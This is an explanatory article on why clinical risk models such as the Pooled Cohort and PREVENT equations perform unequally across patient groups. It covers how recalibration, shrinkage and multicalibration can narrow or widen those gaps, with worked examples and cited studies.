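# Recalibration as a remedy for group performance gaps in clinical risk models

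## Clinical risk models and the ways they can fail one group more than another

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether the patient will have a stroke within ten years. Doctors use these probabilities to help decide who gets a drug, a scan or an operation. Many risk models are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. One of the simplest repairs is recalibration, which keeps the existing model but adjusts its probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. Whether this narrows the gap between two groups depends a good deal on the kind of accuracy measured.

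### From a patient's record to a prescription

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013 for adults without cardiovascular disease. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, race, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, and whether the patient takes blood pressure drugs, has diabetes or smokes. The equations estimate the probability that the patient will have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary disease, within ten years. The American College of Cardiology's online calculator, the *ASCVD Risk Estimator* (2024), uses the same outcome. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the equations are based on data from more than 24,000 people aged 40 to 79 in four American community studies, with separate equations by sex and race.

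Doctors turn a predicted risk into a treatment decision by using a decision threshold, the risk at or above which they flag the patient or offer treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *2018 Guideline on the Management of Blood Cholesterol* (2019) set two important thresholds, at 7.5% and 20%. For most adults aged 40 to 75 without diabetes, a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more called for a discussion of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) and, if the discussion favoured treatment, a moderate dose intended to lower LDL cholesterol by 30% to 49%. At 20% or more, the aim was a reduction of at least 50%. Family history or a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries could decide an uncertain case.

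A threshold also reflects a judgement about harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for every patient treated who does have the event. By the same arithmetic, the limit is about twelve at a threshold of 7.5% and four at 20%. These ratios hold only if the predicted risks are accurate, so that about 7.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% have the event.

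Both the equations and the treatment thresholds have since changed. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 guideline and adopted a newer model, the PREVENT equations. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, write that a statin is now reasonable from a ten-year risk of 3%, recommended from 5%, and recommended at high intensity from 10%. These thresholds are lower largely because PREVENT produces lower risk estimates. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) puts them about 40% to 50% below those of the older equations, and about as many American adults reach 3% on the new scale as reached 5% on the old. A threshold therefore means little apart from the model it is used with. The 7.5% and 20% thresholds are no longer current clinical advice, but much of the research on group gaps used the older equations.

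### Measuring how well a model does

Van Calster and colleagues applied the standard measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability before surgery that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The base rate, which is the proportion of a group that has the event, was therefore 49%.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients. The AUC measures this as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it did so 91% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Studies that follow patients over years usually report a closely related measure, the C index or C statistic, which is read the same way. The AUC depends only on rank, so dividing all the model's probabilities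 by 100 would leave it unchanged.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Among patients given a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the event. Calibration has several measures because predictions can be wrong in more than one way.

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. For ADNEX it was 1.23 (434 cancers against roughly 353 expected), so the model underestimated risk on average. The calibration intercept measures the same average error as the constant that must be added to the log-odds of every prediction to make the totals agree. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means underestimation. The ADNEX intercept was 0.81. Adding this to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which turns a prediction of 10% into one of 20%.

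The calibration slope measures whether a model's predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predictions. A slope of 1 means the spread is right, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at most risk and too low for those at least risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close enough to 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a worse case in *Calibration*, where a model for obstructed coronary arteries had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck.

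The integrated calibration index is the average distance between each patient's predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome at that level of predicted risk, estimated from a smoothed curve. If the predictions are two percentage points off for half the patients and four points off for the rest, the index is 0.03. The index doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

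All of these measures can indicate perfect calibration across a whole population even when the model is wrong for every group in it. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 15% and 5%, and a model gives every patient a risk of 10%. Overall, 10% of patients have the event, so the observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1 and the integrated calibration index is 0. Yet the model underestimates risk by a third in the first group and predicts twice the actual risk in the second, which only a check within each group would reveal.

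Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of patients without the event whom it flags, both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with a malignant tumour, a sensitivity of 95%, and 164 of the 460 women without one, a false-positive rate of 36%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

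Poor calibration can cause a lot of harm without changing the AUC. The 2019 paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, which ranked patients almost equally well (AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776). At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the Framingham model, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

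### Three different gaps

A model can therefore perform worse for a group in at least three ways. Its probabilities can be further from the truth (a gap in calibration), it can rank the group's patients less well (a gap in discrimination), or it can miss more of them or raise more false alarms at a given threshold (a gap in error rates). These gaps need not occur together.

The PREVENT equations, which do not use race, showed a calibration gap but little discrimination gap between White and Asian adults in California. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, applied them to 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. The C index was 0.764 among White adults and 0.773 among Asian adults, a trivial difference. But the basic version of the equations predicted 16% fewer cardiovascular events than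 occurred among White adults and 18% more than occurred among Asian adults. (Au and colleagues divide predicted by observed events, the reverse of the ratio above, so their figures of 0.84 and 1.18 become observed-to-expected ratios of about 1.19 and 0.85.) The overestimate also varied among Asian subgroups. It was 39% among Korean adults but only 6% among Filipino adults.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the same directions at Sutter Health in Northern California, though it concluded that the equations performed well overall. A major weakness is that the analysis excluded 339,715 patients for missing predictors, nearly as many as the 361,778 it kept. The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues,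 2026) reported consistent performance across subgroups at Duke University's health system, with a modest underestimate of five-year risk. It seems safer to assume that a model's calibration gap depends on where the model is used.

The older equations show how such a gap can affect treatment. Zhang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated ten-year risk at Kaiser Permanente by 68% in White women and 125% in Black men. If the error were the same at every level of risk, a predicted risk of 7.5% would correspond to a true risk of about 4.5% for a White woman and 3.3% for a Black man. Some of the overestimate may come from how the researchers counted heart attacks, but it still reached 106% when they used a broader definition.

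The group with the largest error in predicted risk can have a smaller share of misclassified patients than another group. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, a study of the US veterans' health system, compared the Pooled Cohort Equations with a model fitted to veterans' own records, using a five-year risk threshold of 3.75%. For 18.6% of white men, the older equations predicted a risk above the threshold while the veterans' model predicted one below it. The same was true for 13.6% of black men, 5.2% of black women and 3.9% of white women. The number of people near the threshold presumably matters as much as the size of the error in their predicted risk.

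A model can discriminate worse in one group than another even when it is equally well calibrated in both. If it gives every patient in a group that group's base rate, its predictions are perfectly calibrated for the group but do not distinguish between patients, so the AUC is 0.5. Real cases are less extreme. In the data of Yan and colleagues, PREVENT's predictions of heart attack and stroke had a C statistic of 0.82 among Asian Indian patients and 0.78 among Mexican patients, with calibration slopes of 1.01 and 0.98. (They calculated the slope by fitting a straight line through tenths of the patients rather than by logistic regression, but the target is still 1.) The difference in discrimination is small, and the confidence intervals meet at 0.80. Differences between age groups can be larger. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid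 and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Pooled Cohort Equation for White women had a C index of 0.655 at ages 40 to 49 and 0.580 at ages 70 to 79 in a large set of American health records.

The same researchers studied CHARGE-AF, a score for the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), with a threshold of 5%. Its discrimination was nearly the same for Black and White patients, but its error rates differed widely. Among people aged 75 to 84 in those American records, sensitivity was 17 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients, and the false-positive rate was 23 points lower. The score counts White race as raising risk, so Black patients get lower predictions and fewer of them exceed the threshold, whether or not they go on to develop the condition.

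A model can perform differently across groups even when it leaves out the group attribute. CHARGE-AF does not use sex, and it discriminated better among women than among men, but at ages 65 to 74 its sensitivity was 31 points lower for women and its false-positive rate was 33 points lower. Either error rate alone is not enough to tell whether women are worse off under such a score, because that depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

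### Where the gaps come from

The most familiar cause is that the data behind the model include too few patients from the group. Au and colleagues note that Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people made up less than 3% of the sample behind PREVENT but about 6% of the US population. The Pooled Cohort Equations had no version for people who were neither Black nor White, so Kartoun and colleagues followed earlier practice and used the White equations for them.

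A model can also fail one group more than another because it lacks a relevant predictor. If poverty raises the risk of heart disease and the model has no input for it, the model will underestimate poor patients' risk. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for those of non-Dutch origin.

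Adding predictors may not close the gap between groups. The fuller version of PREVENT can include blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. In the study by Au and colleagues, using this version brought the ratio of predicted to observed events closer to 1 among Asian adults, from 1.18 to 0.96, but further from 1 among White adults, from 0.84 to 0.63. The gap between the groups barely changed. Most patients had no recorded result for either laboratory test, so the study is weak evidence of how much the extra information could help.

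Differences in base rates can also cause performance gaps when the model's inputs do not account for them. A model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rarer, and the same can happen between groups within one health system. At Kaiser Permanente, the rate of cardiovascular events, adjusted for age and sex, was 5.2 per 1,000 person-years among White adults and 3.7 among Asian adults. Gaps can also arise when recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group than another, or when patients or care change after a hospital starts using the model.

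### How seldom anyone checks

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked at how often the developers of prominent models examine performance differences between groups. They searched Google Scholar in November 2023 for highly cited papers in high-impact journals and included 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of the 45 reported a fairness metric, such as equal opportunity (the same sensitivity in every group) or equalized odds (the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate). The reviewers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because that work began when such measures were already well known.

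Despite the count of zero out of 45, some papers did look at groups. The reviewers describe comparisons of AUC by sex or race as "somewhat common", and some papers checked calibration by group, though not routinely. Eight of the 45 built separate models for men and women, and none did so by race or ethnicity. The data often would not have supported much more, since 18 of the 24 papers with information on race or ethnicity drew more than half their patients from a single group.

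The sample covers two diseases and leans towards famous papers, so it probably misses some of the more careful recent work. A quick search of PubMed in January 2025 found five new risk models, for conditions including pre-eclampsia and postpartum depression, whose developers had made fairness metrics a core part of testing. Chakradeo and colleagues describe fairness reporting as mandatory under TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for papers on prediction models that came out after all 45 papers in the review.

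## How recalibration changes a model's predictions, for everyone or by group

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's predictions with a correction fitted to patients whose outcomes are known. If a hospital's model predicts a 12% risk for a group of patients but only 7% of them have the event, a correction can change the 12% to 7% without anyone knowing why the model was wrong. Corrections differ mainly in how flexibly they can change the predictions, and the more flexible ones need data from more patients.

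### From a single shift to a staircase

Most corrections work on the log-odds, or logit. A risk p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of those odds. A risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) has a logit of about −2.20, and a risk of 50% has a logit of 0. Adding a number to a logit and converting back always gives a risk between 0 and 1, which is not true of adding percentage points. The standard formula is

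logit(p_new) = a + b·logit(p_old)

where p_old is the original prediction, p_new is the corrected one, a is the intercept and b is the slope.

The simplest correction fixes b at 1 and estimates only a, which makes the average predicted risk equal the observed rate in the patients used for fitting. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, describe a case where this was enough. A model for indolent (low-threat) prostate cancer was developed in clinical patients, 20% of whom had an indolent tumour. Among 278 men from a Rotterdam screening study, 49% did, so the model's predictions were far too low. The slope was 1.01, so the spread of the predictions was right, and the average could be fixed by adding 2.58 to every logit, a shift large enough to turn a prediction of 10% into one of 59%.

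Logistic recalibration estimates a and b together by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on logit(p_old), so it can correct the spread of the predictions as well as their average. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. In machine learning it is usually called Platt scaling, though some versions use the model's raw score or probability in the regression instead of the logit.

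Mishra and colleagues recalibrated the Pooled Cohort Equations in 538 Black men from the American Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis. The average predicted ten-year risk was 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had an event. The fitted intercept was −0.911 and the slope was 0.856, which lower a prediction of 12.5% to 7.1% and one of 7.5% to 4.5%. After recalibration, a man would reach the 7.5% treatment threshold only if his original prediction was at least about 13.3%. Sensitivity at that threshold fell from 87% to 55%, and the false-positive rate fell from 65% to 35%.

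Errors far from the treatment threshold don't affect who gets treatment, so Mishra and colleagues also tried a version of logistic recalibration that gives more weight to patients near it. They scored it by standardised net benefit, which counts true positives, subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm, and gives a perfect model a score of 1. In these men, the weighted version scored 0.295 and ordinary logistic recalibration scored 0.165. The confidence intervals are very wide (0.013 to 0.577 for the weighted version), as expected with roughly 38 events.

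An intercept and a slope cannot repair every pattern of error. If a model's predictions are accurate at low and high risks but too high in between, no choice of a and b will correct the middle without making the ends less accurate. Isotonic regression can, because it assumes only that the true risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. It sorts patients by predicted risk and, wherever the observed rate drops from one set to the next, gives both sets their combined rate, so the corrected risk rises in steps. Suppose equal numbers of patients have predictions of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the event occurs in 4%, 12% and 10% of them. Isotonic regression would give 4% to the patients at 5% and 11% to everyone else.

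A step function can fit almost any rising pattern, including one that exists only by chance in a small sample. Mishra and colleagues warn about this overfitting and note that some flexible methods have performed poorly on models built with logistic regression.

Refitting goes further than recalibration by re-estimating the weight of every predictor. In the prostate example, the refitted model was overfitted, with an optimism-corrected calibration slope of 0.86, and only 0.76 when Vergouwe and colleagues used the first 100 patients. They propose a series of statistical tests to find the simplest update that a full refit does not significantly improve on. The tests selected the intercept correction for the prostate model and the full refit for a model of death after head injury, with 822 patients, although that refit raised the C statistic only from 0.84 to 0.85.

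Simple corrections also do well in other comparisons. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, concluded that researchers should attempt more extensive revisions only with relatively large samples. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, a study of repeated updating, neither constant refitting nor the testing procedure ever beat recalibration, and both often needed substantially more data to match it.

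### A separate correction for each group

Group recalibration gives each group g its own intercept and slope:

logit(p_new) = a_g + b_g·logit(p_old)

Suppose a model is accurate in one group but underestimates risk in another, for which the best correction is a = 0.5 and b = 1. In the underestimated group, a prediction of 10% has a logit of −2.20. Adding 0.5 gives −1.70, which converts back to about 15.5%. The same shift turns 1% into 1.6% and 40% into 52%, because it multiplies the odds, not the risk, by 1.65. In the other group, a prediction of 10% stays at 10%. To apply such a correction, the hospital must know each patient's group, even if the model never uses that information.

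As long as b is positive, the adjustment is strictly increasing, so patients within a group stay in the same order of predicted risk and each group's AUC is unchanged. (Isotonic regression is a partial exception, since its flat steps create ties, which can change the AUC slightly.) Recalibration therefore cannot close a gap in discrimination. If the model gives 10% to two patients in the same group whose true risks are 5% and 15%, any recalibration will give them both the same new prediction.

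Recalibrating by group can change how patients rank across groups. A patient whose prediction rises from 10% to 15.5% now ranks above patients in the other group with a prediction of 12%, so the AUC for the whole population may rise or fall. More patients in the underestimated group will also exceed any fixed threshold, just as if the hospital had lowered the threshold for that group alone.

For the same reason, recalibration cannot reduce one kind of error in a group at a given threshold without increasing the other. The Black men in the example above had fewer false alarms but more missed events.

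### How many patients a correction needs

The number of events limits a correction more than the number of patients does. An intercept correction estimates one parameter per group and logistic recalibration estimates two, so six groups require six or twelve parameters. Isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters, because the data determine how many steps its fitted curve has.

A correction for a small group can be very unstable. If 200 patients all have a predicted risk of 10% and 31 of them (15.5%) have the event, the estimated intercept is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.88. The corrected risk could reasonably be anything from 11% to 21%. With 2,000 patients and 310 events, the range would be 14% to 17%.

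There is no agreed minimum sample size for fitting a correction by group. In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (2005), Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues suggested at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the easier task of checking a model in new patients. Few hospitals will have 100 events in every group they care about.

A dataset can be large enough overall but too small for some groups. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined a planned model of acute kidney injury with 795 patients, well above the 511 that an earlier formula required. They calculated that the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk would be, on average, 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients (for example, from 5% to 40%). These figures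 are for a new model with nine predictor terms. A two-number correction would be less uncertain, but predictions would still be least certain for small groups.

In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the White version of the Pooled Cohort Equations for six groups in Singapore (Chinese, Malay and Indian men and women), using a rescaling method related to logistic recalibration. In the 6,900 people they used for fitting, the predicted number of events was close to the observed number in every group, though Chinese women had only about 42 events and no group had more than 104.

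The recalibrated equations were less accurate in a second cohort of 8,385 people. They predicted about 75 events among Chinese women, where 50 occurred, and 112 among Malay women, where 151 occurred. The errors largely cancelled out, so the predicted total for the whole cohort was only 3% too high. The recalibrated equations still did better than the originals. The misses probably reflect more than sampling error, because people in the second cohort were about 13 years older on average and more often had diabetes and high blood pressure.

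### Pulling small groups towards the average

One remedy for unstable corrections is shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the estimate for everyone. The usual formula for the intercept is

a_shrunk = w·a_group + (1 − w)·a_overall, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the group's own estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true corrections across groups. A large group has a small s, so w is close to 1 and the group mostly keeps its own estimate. A small group borrows more from the rest.

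Suppose the overall correction is 0.1 and τ is 0.2. For the group of 200 patients above, s is about 0.195, which gives a weight of 0.51 and a shrunken intercept of about 0.3. A prediction of 10% then becomes 13%. For the group of 2,000, the weight is 0.91, and the same prediction becomes 15%.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted average to stabilize performance estimates for small subgroups, but not to recalibrate a model. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) compared ways of drawing calibration curves for several hospitals. In simulated and synthetic data, a mixed model, which shares information between hospitals in the same way, came closest to the true curves, both overall and for each hospital. With small samples, however, an ordinary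 curve had a similar calibration error. Both papers are indirect evidence because neither tested shrunken corrections for patient groups.

Shrinkage can be unfair to small groups. If the small group in the example really does need a correction of 0.5, its patients will still get predictions that are too low, and the smaller the group, the more of the error remains. The argument for shrinkage is that the unshrunk estimate would, on average, be further from the truth.

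### When one correction for everyone widens the gap

The simplest way to avoid small samples is to fit one correction to all patients. This can make the model better overall but worse for a minority. Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk for everyone, while the true risk is 10% for nine-tenths of patients and 20% for the rest. The predictions are off by five percentage points in both groups. The overall rate is 11%, so an intercept correction changes every prediction to 11%. The average error falls from 5 points to 1.8, but while the majority's error falls to one point, the minority's rises to nine.

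Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*. They used records of 8.9 million hospital admissions in Ontario between 2004 and 2022 to predict which patients aged 65 or over would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. This happened in about 9% of the admissions. Their main model used a form of gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

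Before recalibration, the model's predictions were far too high, with a calibration intercept of −2.26, probably because the researchers had trained it on a sample balanced between the two outcomes. Platt scaling, fitted to everyone together, cut the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) from 0.175 to 0.069. The expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed risk across bands of patients, fell from 0.323 to 0.138. The AUC stayed at 0.822.

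Yet the same correction increased differences in calibration between groups. Ghazalbash and colleagues compared women with men, rural with urban residents, and people from areas of high residential instability (where more people live alone or don't own their homes) with people from other areas. For each pair, they divided one group's expected calibration error by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the errors are equal. The correction for everyone moved these ratios further from 1.

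The ratio between groups' errors can rise even when every group's predictions improve. If two groups' errors fall from 10 and 12 points to 1 and 2, for example, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2. The overall improvement in Ontario was large enough that this may well have happened there. The finding is good evidence that Platt scaling helped some groups more than others, but weaker evidence that it harmed any group.

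Separate Platt scaling for each group helped only in part. The best results came from fitting one correction for areas of high residential instability and another for the rest. The ratio for sex was then 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and for residential instability itself stayed between 1.21 and 1.36, outside the researchers' 20% margin. Oddly, a correction fitted by residential instability left a gap on that very measure, perhaps because the errors followed a pattern that an intercept and slope could not match. Fitting by sex nearly equalised the sexes but did less for residential instability. Every patient belongs to a group of each kind, so correcting for one kind can disturb the results for another.

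The ranking results largely matched the theory. The ratio of AUCs between groups stayed between 0.966 and 0.989 under every correction, while a measure of ranking across groups shifted from about 0.9 to 1.1 for sex and residential instability. None of these figures has a confidence interval.

### Correcting each population separately

Separate corrections are most useful when a model errs in opposite directions in different populations. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues, 2026) tested five diabetes models in 1,607 Ghanaians (some living in Ghana and some abroad), 515 Black South Africans in Soweto and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. The outcome was dysglycaemia, which includes both diabetes and the raised blood sugar that precedes it. The researchers expected the models to underestimate risk because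 they were designed to predict diabetes alone.

Most of the models underestimated risk, some drastically. The African Diabetes Risk Model predicted 92% fewer cases than occurred in Soweto and 96% fewer than occurred in Sweden. The clinical version of the Framingham model predicted 55% fewer cases than occurred in Soweto but 78% more than occurred in Sweden. No single shift could have corrected the Framingham model in both places, because raising its predictions for Soweto would have worsened its overestimate in Sweden.

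Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues fitted a new intercept and slope for each model in each cohort. The ratio of predicted to observed cases and the calibration slope were then close to 1 in every cohort. The integrated calibration index was at most 2.3 percentage points among Ghanaians and Swedes and 3.4 in Soweto. After recalibration, the models were still generally more accurate for women than for men among Ghanaians and Swedes, while differences by sex in Soweto followed no consistent pattern.

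This result is better than Ontario's, but the test was easier. The researchers appear to have checked the corrections on the same people they used to fit them. If so, the average prediction and the calibration slope were certain to be right. The Singapore results suggest that the corrected predictions would be less accurate in a new sample. The models also remained poor at ranking patients, with C statistics below 0.7 in every cohort before and after recalibration.

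The Swedish overestimate also shows the danger of correcting an error without finding its cause. More than three-quarters of the Swedish participants had no recorded HDL cholesterol, so the researchers left it out of the Framingham model. Among the 664 people who had a measurement, the full model, with HDL included, predicted 26% fewer cases than occurred. A clinic that lowered everyone's predictions to fix the overestimate, and later began entering HDL cholesterol, would be lowering predictions that were already too low. Mishra and colleagues advise looking for the source of a calibration error before recalibrating, for much the same reason.

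### When recalibration is too little

Recalibration is also insufficient when a predictor matters more in one group than in another. Adjusting the intercept and slope changes predictions by the same amount for all patients in a group who had the same predicted risk, whichever predictors produced it. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors.

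Recalibration corrects only the final risk, so it cannot fix a poorly chosen cut-off inside the model. Waist size in the diabetes study may be an example. FINDRISK, a Finnish model, sorts people into waist categories, and the usual cut-off of 80 cm for women may be too low for Black South African women. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues cite evidence that 91.8 cm would suit them better. After recalibration, FINDRISK was the most accurate of the five models among Ghanaians and Swedes but the least accurate in Soweto.

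Better training data might help where recalibration does not. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, compared the two using eICU, a database of American intensive-care patients. For each of 12 hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, then retrained it after adding 1,000 more from one of the hospitals. They did this with and without recalibration by isotonic regression, which they fitted to 200 further patients, and measured the change in accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) for each racial group. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

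| Group | Best: data only | Best: data and calibration | Median: data only | Median: data and calibration | Worst: data only | Worst: data and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +2.2 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining well-chosen data with calibration generally works best, and that calibration improves the worst cases. Their figures support the second claim only for White patients. With the worst choice of data, calibration turned a loss of 3.4 points into a gain of 1.2 for White patients, but it increased the loss for Black patients and nearly quadrupled it for patients in the "Other" category. The result for Black patients (−5.9, with a margin of 4.3) could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for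 the drop of 13.0 points in the "Other" category, which has a margin of 4.4.

The pattern may have arisen because the researchers fitted one calibration curve to all patients. At nine of the 12 hospitals, the "Other" category made up 5% or less of patients. A sample of 200 would usually include about ten or fewer of them, so the curve would mostly reflect everyone else. The study gives reason for caution about fitting a flexible correction to a small pooled sample, but it does not show how group recalibration would have performed.

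Tan and colleagues also found that the best choice of data without calibration usually outperformed the worst choice with it. That comparison favours data selection, because it compares its best result with the worst result of calibration. Choosing data well is also difficult, since adding hospitals with more patients from a group, or with patients more like those at the target hospital, did not reliably raise accuracy for that group.

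Accuracy did track the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the event. If a model flags 30% of a group in which 10% have the event, it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Added data that narrowed this difference tended to improve accuracy for minority groups. A hospital can measure the difference only if it has outcome records for that group, which it would also need for group recalibration.

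The researchers repeated the data experiments on MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, where the task was to predict death in hospital. They did not repeat the reported calibration comparison. Adding emergency admissions to the training data for urgent admissions hardly changed overall accuracy but lowered it by 4.2 points in one minority group. The study's tables are inconsistent about whether that group was Black or Asian patients. Either way, it had fewer than 20 urgent admissions, too few to estimate the harm reliably or to fit a separate correction for it.

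## Recalibrating many overlapping groups at once

A hospital that recalibrates its model by sex and then by ethnicity can still give older women of one ethnicity predictions that are badly wrong. Multicalibration is meant to correct many groups together by requiring the model to be calibrated in every group on a list. The list may be very long, and its groups may overlap.

### How two corrections can miss the same patients

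Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 4,000 patients over 65, with 1,000 patients in each combination of sex and ethnicity. The table shows how many actually have the event.

| | Ethnicity A | Ethnicity B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Men | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Women and men both have the event 10% of the time, as predicted, so recalibrating by sex changes nothing. Recalibrating by ethnicity changes nothing either. Yet the predictions are four percentage points too low for older women of ethnicity A and four points too high for older women of ethnicity B.

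Separate adjustments for sex and ethnicity add together, so they can't fully correct an error that affects women of one ethnicity but not women of another. The second adjustment can also undo part of the first.

The number of groups grows quickly if each combination of characteristics gets its own correction. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnicities, three income levels and two categories of immigration history make 240 groups, and many of them will have too few patients to support a separate correction.

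### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. Take a group S and a predicted risk v, and let S_v be the members of S to whom the model gives v. The model is calibrated on S, within a tolerance α, if

|average true risk in S_v − v| ≤ α

for every v, leaving aside a small share of the group whose predicted values are too rare to check. The model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if this holds for every group in the collection. With α at two percentage points, women over 75 with a predicted risk of 10% must have an average true risk between 8% and 12%. The same must hold for people with diabetes who have that prediction, and for women over 75 with diabetes.

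The collection can be huge. One option that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention is to include every group defined by a combination of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, that makes 77,520 groups, most of which may have nothing to do with race or sex. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because one such group is the patients who will go on to have the event, and the only calibrated prediction for them is 100%. A hospital must be able to identify each group from the data it has when it makes the prediction, and each group must meet a minimum size.

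Multicalibration requires much more than calibration for a few broad groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company could assign all its Ashkenazi customers the same raised risk estimate and be perfectly calibrated for them as a group. To be multicalibrated, it would also have to distinguish customers at higher and lower risk within that group, as far as the listed subgroups allow.

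### The algorithm

The method starts with a finished model and a set of patients whose outcomes are known. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Divide the predicted risks into ranges, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%. The members of one group whose predictions fall in one range form a cell.
2. In each cell with enough patients, compare the mean predicted risk with the observed rate.
3. If they differ by more than α in some cell, add the difference to every prediction in that cell.
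4. Sort the changed predictions into ranges again and go back to step 2. Stop when no cell is off by more than α.

In the example above, let α be one percentage point and let the groups be the two sexes, the two ethnicities and their four combinations. At first, the predictions are wrong only for the combinations. The algorithm might begin with women of ethnicity A and raise their predictions from 10% to 14%. The mean prediction for all women is now 12%, against an observed 10%, so the next step might lower every woman's prediction by two points. That undoes half of the first correction, leaving women of ethnicity A at 12%, but it also moves women of ethnicity B from 10% to 8%, closer to their true 6%. Further steps bring all four combinations to their true rates.

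To use the recalibrated model on new patients, a hospital has to keep a record of the corrections. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* was mainly theoretical, and its published procedure did not produce such a record, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out. The later paper's procedure stores each correction as a rule in a list and applies the rules to new predictions in the order they were made.

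### Why the corrections come to an end

The process eventually finishes, even though one correction can partly undo another, because every step lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero.

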